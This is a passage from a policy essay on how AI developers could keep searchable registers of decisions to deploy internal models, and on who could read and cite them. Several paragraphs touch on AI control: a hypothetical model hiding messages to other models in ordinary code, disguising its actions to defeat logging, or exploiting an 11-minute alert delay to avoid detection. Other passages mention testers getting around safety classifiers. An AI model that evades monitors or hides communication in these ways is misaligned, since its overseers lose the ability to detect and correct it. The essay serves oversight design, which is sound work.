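The company would also have to choose how strictly the rankings bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* reports no consensus on why arguments from precedent have force, or whether they have any rational force. Inside a company, that force would have to come from a rule the company adopts.

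A sensible rule would make approvals easier to reopen than refusals, since a mistaken approval can do more harm. In Case 3, the owner would have to refuse unless someone with enough authority overruled Case 2 in writing. In a repeat of Case 1, the owner could still refuse but would have to explain why. An expired approval would drop out of the ranking, which would limit the kind of drift that led NASA to accept damaged seals.

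### What the model cannot do

The reason model does not determine which factors staff should list. In Case 3, no threshold question is open, which could mean that tests placed the AI model well below the threshold or that nobody tested it. If test results were good, staff can list them as a new factor in favor of use, and the company may then distinguish Case 2. If nobody tested the model, staff should list the missing test as a factor against use. Mullins warns against assuming that a fact is false merely because no information supports it.

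The basic model of precedent cannot represent differences of degree either. It treats access as restricted whether 40 people have it or 400, and a threshold question as unresolved whether the AI system barely raises the question or almost certainly exceeds the threshold. Legal theorists have extended the model to handle degrees, but a developer would still need measurements that stay comparable as its tests change.

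New kinds of risk are a more serious problem. Suppose a model has full logging, restricted access and an unresolved threshold, but has also learned to hide messages to other models in ordinary code. If nobody lists this as a factor, the case looks like a repeat of Case 1, and under the reason model the company must allow the use. The form should therefore include a field for anything present in this case but absent from every decision it cites. Once somebody names the new risk, the owner is free to refuse the use because of it.

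An old factor can also stop supporting the outcome it once favored. Full logging counted in favor of use because people could read the logs and catch sabotage. If a later model can disguise what it is doing, even complete logging no longer helps much. Mullins acknowledges that the model of precedent connects factors directly to outcomes and leaves out the steps between them. The owner needs to write those steps down and make the approval expire if one of them no longer holds.

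*Closing the Loop* (2026) argues that as decisions accumulate, Horty's ranking becomes more complete and precedent settles more cases. This is plausible for a court that hears thousands of similar disputes. But a developer makes far fewer major decisions, and they concern models that keep gaining new abilities. Its ranking would probably stay incomplete, which would make it more useful for catching contradictions than for deciding new cases.

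### A complete entry

The fictional developer calls its model Heron 3 and numbers Cases 1, 2 and 3 as R-14, R-19 and R-26. It might record Case 2 as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | R-19, March 9, 2027 |
| Exact question | May 40 named engineers use Heron 3 as a coding agent with open internet access for 90 days? |
| Model version and use | Heron 3, version of February 17. It can run code and edit the company's internal software. |
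| Evidence | The model solved 31 of 50 hacking tasks on February 24, so we cannot rule out that it has reached the threshold. Logging captured all 600 trial sessions. Serious alerts took a median of 11 minutes to reach a person. We have not tested the model on live websites. |
| Objections and replies | *Objection, from a software engineer:* R-14 approved the same model with the same safeguards, and working offline costs each of us several hours a week. *Reply:* R-14 covered a model that could not reach outside systems. We accept the lost time. |
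| Outcome | Refused. R-14 still permits offline use. |
| Deciding reasons | Internet access. In 11 minutes the model could attack an outside system before anyone read the alert, and limiting the number of users would not prevent this. We would refuse even if the threshold question were resolved. Distinguishes R-14, which did not involve internet access. |
| Named owner | Dana Okafor, head of model security |
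| Authority level | Level 2. The chief executive or the board may overrule. |
| Expiry conditions | Stands until overruled. Review by September 9, 2027, or sooner if staff build a gateway that blocks unapproved websites. |
| Later history | Followed in R-26 (May 2027), on internet access. Distinguished in R-31 (July 2027), because a gateway limited the model to 12 approved websites. |

The sentence about refusing even if the threshold question were resolved is probably the most useful one for later teams. It shows that the owner deliberately chose the broader reason, so the team in R-26 could not easily claim that she had meant something narrower. The record is also valuable because it documents a refusal, which the next team might otherwise never hear about.

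### The smallest version

A developer could start with a shared spreadsheet and one kind of decision, such as giving staff access to a new internal model or widening that access. Each row would need eight entries:

- identifier and date
- exact question, including the model version and use
- outcome
- deciding reason
- strongest objection and the reply
- named owner
- expiry date
- closest earlier decision, and whether this one follows, distinguishes or overrules it

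The evidence could stay in the test reports that staff already write, with a dated copy attached to the row. The company wouldn't need special software or codes for the factors. Searching the last column for an identifier would bring up that decision's later history, so the spreadsheet would also work as a basic citator. Staff could begin by entering the approvals still in force, so that people have something to cite from the first day.

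The register would bind mainly through two rules. Nobody would get access to the model until the row was complete, and the owner would have to respond to any earlier row that a colleague cited before the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge. The company could also count how often a colleague cited an earlier row that the owner had overlooked. If that second count were still zero after a year, either the owners were unusually thorough or their colleagues were not using the register.

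## Who could read and cite the record, and what would that cost?

A company would keep its decision register internally, and its executives would decide who could read it. A past decision can restrain those executives only if someone else can read it and get a response when they cite it. Most potential readers can currently do neither, and the outsiders with the most access depend largely on the developer's goodwill for a response.

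### Staff and directors

Anthropic's full Risk Report reaches at least 200 employees, but no developer is publicly known to give staff a right to read the reasoning behind each approval of an internal model. Kwon and Casper explain that SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and to give those who use it monthly updates on the investigation. Like Anthropic's own reporting channels, it would do little for an engineer who merely thought a new approval contradicted an earlier refusal, and it may not cover engineers outside the safety teams.

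Directors are better placed to read the record. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI, lets a director inspect company records for purposes related to the role. A board can also replace a chief executive who refuses to explain a decision. But directors have to know what to ask for, as Helen Toner did when she wanted proof of the GPT-4 approvals.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules deal with internal use.

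| Rules | In force | What developers do about internal use | What they write down or keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | Unredacted text of any required publication they redact, for five years |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Underlying duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release | A model report that justifies accepting the risks |
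| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | January 1, 2027 | Send the state similar quarterly summaries | A registration statement, renewed every two years |

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a decision record. Its signatories must explain in the model report why they consider the risks acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification, and how they decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. OpenAI's promise to record when a justification may lapse closely follows this text.

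However, a developer's duty to write a model report begins when it places a model on the EU market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for purely internal models, European regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework, which is a "high-level description" in the Code's words. The law could be read more broadly. Under one of its recitals, a model counts as placed on the market once the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the law defines putting into service to include the developer's own use. On that reading, which is untested, the developer might owe a model report for many internal models too.

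California and New York require the summaries whether or not a model is released. The state officials who receive them do not get the underlying test results and have no independent way to check the company's account. The summaries can also miss gradual changes to internal models. Kwon and Casper point out that if a company judges each change too small to matter, it has nothing new to disclose until the next quarterly summary.

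Regulators also cannot ask for a decision they have never heard of. New York's register will identify the companies but not the models they use internally. A list of decision numbers, with the question each one settled, would largely solve this, because an official could then request the full record of any that looked important.

California's summaries of internal use are unlikely to reach many readers. They go to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill text published by Sidley, and are exempt from public records requests. State officials may forward reports of serious incidents and employees' concerns to legislators and other agencies, after weighing trade secrets, public safety and security. That clause, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, does not mention the summaries. The first annual report to the Legislature, due on January 1, 2027, covers critical safety incidents, according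 to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so it would leave out the approvals that went well and most of the refusals.

Regulators have some power over what a developer tells them. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and impose much larger fines. An official who received two conflicting justifications from a developer could ask about them, but none of these rules requires the developer to explain why it decided two similar cases differently.

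### What developers could report about internal models

SB 53 and the EU Code leave open exactly which facts about internal models developers should report. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. They give priority to four:

- which worrying behaviors the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
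- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards it has for internal models
- what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

Developers would publish general answers and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report to a section in each system card, because a system card may leave out internal work unrelated to the model being released.

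Some facts of this kind are already public. For example, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before it deployed Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company. Employees and outsiders can therefore ask whether the next model got the same 24 hours and, if not, why.

None of the proposed questions covers why a company approved a particular use, or who approved it. The scheme would help people compare a developer's practices over time, but they would still have to guess at the reasons. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify the answers. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, since a written report could later be used to challenge the developer. This is less reassuring for internal models, because outsiders may never be able to test one and discover any discrepancy.

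### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators can see much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. Anthropic had promised in September to strengthen independent assessment. It also cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's short account of the accord doesn't mention what evaluators may read or whether a company must answer them.

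According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six members of the METR team have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Under the same terms, METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal what they hide.

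METR's largest published study of Anthropic appears to have used broader redaction terms. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

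How much a company wants to hide may depend on the subject. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it marks, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about how fast a company is improving its models is worth more to competitors than evidence about this risk, which may explain the difference.

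An evaluator who reads both versions of a document can also tell the public how they differ. In its public Risk Report for August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than double. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just under double, and it thought the true figure was probably lower but might plausibly be more than double. METR, which read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

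This resembles Lurie's comparison of drug companies' announcements with the FDA's private letters. It matters for precedent because someone who later relied on the public text to cite the August assessment would think the question had been clearer than it was.

METR has also prompted Anthropic to revise its reasoning. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February Risk Report, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR expected the company to revise the public report and published a second review covering the anticipated changes. This is the clearest public example of an outside reader leading a developer to reconsider a safety argument, though the dispute was about current evidence and not an earlier decision.

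### Is METR a real check?

In September, a month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few people, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands, and is too close to the company. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Some of its funding came through a program backed by a grantmaker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic could also end the arrangement if it disliked the results, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

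METR's record answers part of this. An evaluator that was simply protecting Anthropic probably would not have published the two critical reviews. METR can also hire more staff, since its *Updates* page reports about $71 million in new funding commitments over the six months to August. In a statement on the Alignment Forum's METR page, it once made a point of saying that it did not claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight. Independence may be a bigger problem for another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges there that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

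Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar argument. A bank supervisor has funding the bank can't cut off, a known series of steps from a question to an order, and the power to stop certain activities. An evaluator with a desk and the right to publish has none of these. Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with a contract that lets an independent supervisor halt a short list of actions, and later put it into law.

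A contract could give evaluators a right to citation by entitling them to a written reply within, say, two weeks whenever they cite an earlier decision that seems to conflict with a new one. Anthropic could grant this right without letting anyone outside the company block a release.

### Government testers

The US government also examines some models before release, under arrangements that began as voluntary agreements. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In their reports, the institutes described what the models could do but did not rule on whether the companies should release them.

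The testers can influence a developer's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe how both governments' testers got access to non-public versions of the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways around the classifiers, and the companies then strengthened their protections.

The public knows much less about the conversations around these tests. If an official privately advised a company to delay a model or add a safeguard, the company's executives might remember that advice at the next release. Unless somebody published it, outsiders could not cite it or find out whether the government had treated another developer differently. The public evidence does not show how often officials give such advice. A decision record could at least show that the government had commented and how the company responded, even if the comment had to remain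 secret.

### Rivals, legislators and the public

Developers mainly learn about each other's safety work from public documents. Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers at AI companies read rivals' system cards and risk reports for practical ideas, such as how to monitor models, but often find too little detail. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, adds that such details are hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. A developer may therefore make a mistake that a competitor has already recognized and decided not to repeat.

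Legislators have had little more success. On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied a week later that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report, although it accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee could have offered to read the evidence in private, but the letter did not discuss this.

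Anthropic's concern about trade secrets is plausible, especially for data on training. It is weaker for a record of who approved an internal model, what conditions they attached and which earlier decision they followed. These facts would do little to speed up a competitor's research.

Security is a better reason to hold back parts of a record. In the fictional refusal of Heron 3, the owner noted that serious alerts took a median of 11 minutes to reach a person. A later team would need that number, but an attacker or a model trying to avoid detection could use it too. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between how a company trains a model to behave, which it can usually describe safely, and the specific systems that catch bad behavior, which it often can't.

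Every additional reader also gives attackers another place to steal the record from. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave them access to public AI models through its account, and that in May somebody systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it treated both as near misses. An outside evaluator could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive records only on the developer's own computers.

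### When a record becomes evidence

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. An old internal warning can be powerful evidence in a case like this because it shows what the company knew and when. Each side in a civil suit can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. Trade secrets are not automatically exempt, though a judge can restrict who sees them.

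Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If someone wrote a memo in May about the traffic, the state's lawyers would want to see it. The memo might also help OpenAI if it gave a sensible reason for thinking the traffic harmless. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the record defends a reasonable decision that turned out badly. A careful record does, but a jury that already knows about the disaster may still find the decision hard to forgive.

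A decision register would put such evidence in one searchable place, with the objections in their own column. Staff might respond by leaving out their doubts or discussing them by phone. Managers might send every safety review through the legal department, hoping attorney-client privilege would protect it. The privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice but not the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer on an ordinary safety decision does not make it privileged.

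Writing less has legal risks too. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, and the court thought this supported an inference that the directors had made no real effort to monitor it. A court might draw the same inference about an AI developer with no written reasons for approving a dangerous model.

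Courts have more power to demand an answer than any other outside reader, because a witness under oath normally has to respond to questions about an old decision. But they usually become involved after something has gone wrong, to decide whether the company broke the law. If a company treated two similar models differently without harming anyone, the case would probably never reach a judge.

### Does legal protection make people more candid?

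Medicine and aviation have both tried to keep the fear of lawsuits or punishment from discouraging honest safety reviews. US states generally limit how medical peer reviews, in which doctors assess their colleagues' work, can be used in court. A 2005 federal law protects the analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organizations. It doesn't protect the patient's medical chart or other original records, so a patient who sues can still get the basic facts.

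The evidence that this works is mixed. In 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that 97% of hospitals working with a patient safety organization considered it valuable and 80% thought its feedback had helped prevent harm, though these were the hospitals' own opinions. The same office found in 2012 that hospital reporting systems had captured only about 14% of events that harmed Medicare patients, often because staff did not think they had to report the event, a problem that legal protection does little to fix. In 1999 Susan Scheutzow, a lawyer who compared the states' laws, found no sign that stronger protection for peer review led hospitals to report more disciplinary action against doctors.

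Aviation's experience is more encouraging. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration then created a confidential reporting system. Because pilots might distrust an agency that could suspend their licenses, NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

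The system has received well over a million reports, and anyone can search a public database of many of them. This is good evidence that people will describe dangerous events when they trust whoever receives the report. The number of reports doesn't measure how many accidents they prevented.

The same kind of protection would suit an AI tester who reports a near miss or doubts a colleague's results. The case for protecting an executive's final decision is much weaker, because executives have power over other people's safety and should have to answer for how they use it. A developer could still worry that any written criticism would end up in court, so lawmakers could protect candid comments while leaving the test results, the outcome and the official reasons open to investigators. They could make the protection conditional on keeping a complete record.

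Secrecy can also protect an institution from the people it has harmed. In 2004 Florida voters gave patients access to hospitals' records of harmful incidents, overriding much of the records' existing protection. The University of Michigan's health system went further by telling patients about its mistakes and offering compensation where it was at fault. A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that the rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, but the study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that openness inevitably leads to more lawsuits. The result may not carry over to an AI accident that harms thousands of people at once, since the developer could not settle with them one by one.

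### Tiered access or full publication?

Cotra makes the best case for publishing as much evidence as possible. Outside scientists could check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence and whether an evaluator did a good job, and they have less to gain than a company's employees from moving quickly. A private review gives the public only the reviewer's judgment, which is hard to assess while the science of AI risk is immature.

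Under tiered access, different readers see different amounts of the same record. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for scheming, supports a version in which an independent third party examines a developer's sensitive information and publishes only its conclusion. This protects secrets better than publishing the information itself, but the public has to trust the third party. METR's experience suggests that companies may most want to hide the evidence that is most useful for checking a conclusion.

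For internal deployment, tiered access is a better starting point than full publication, which would expose weaknesses in the systems that monitor powerful models. The company should still publish an index listing every decision's number, date, general subject and outcome, so that everyone knows which decisions exist. The table compares each reader's current position with what such a register could add.

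| Reader | Access to internal decisions now | Can this reader require an answer now? | What a tiered register could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Varies; some can read full Risk Reports | Only about certain dangers or violations | Most records, and a written reply to any decision they cite |
| Directors | Broad, if they know what to request | Yes, acting as a board | The full register |
| Embedded evaluators | Broad at Anthropic, by agreement | No known right to a reply | The full register, and replies by a deadline |
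| Regulators | Mainly summaries | Partly, through their legal powers | The index, and any full record on request |
| Rival developers | Public documents | No | Lessons from refusals and near misses, without names |
| Courts | Relevant documents in a lawsuit | Yes | Records that are easier to find and date |
| Public | System cards and redacted reports | No | The index, short reasons and evaluators' comments |

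A company could publish more of each record once the secrets in it had lost their value. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar short delay before publishing how internal and public models are related. For decision records, the company might wait until a year after it stops using the model, and even then withhold weaknesses that its current models share. It should set the publication date when it makes the decision, and let an embedded evaluator comment publicly on any extension.
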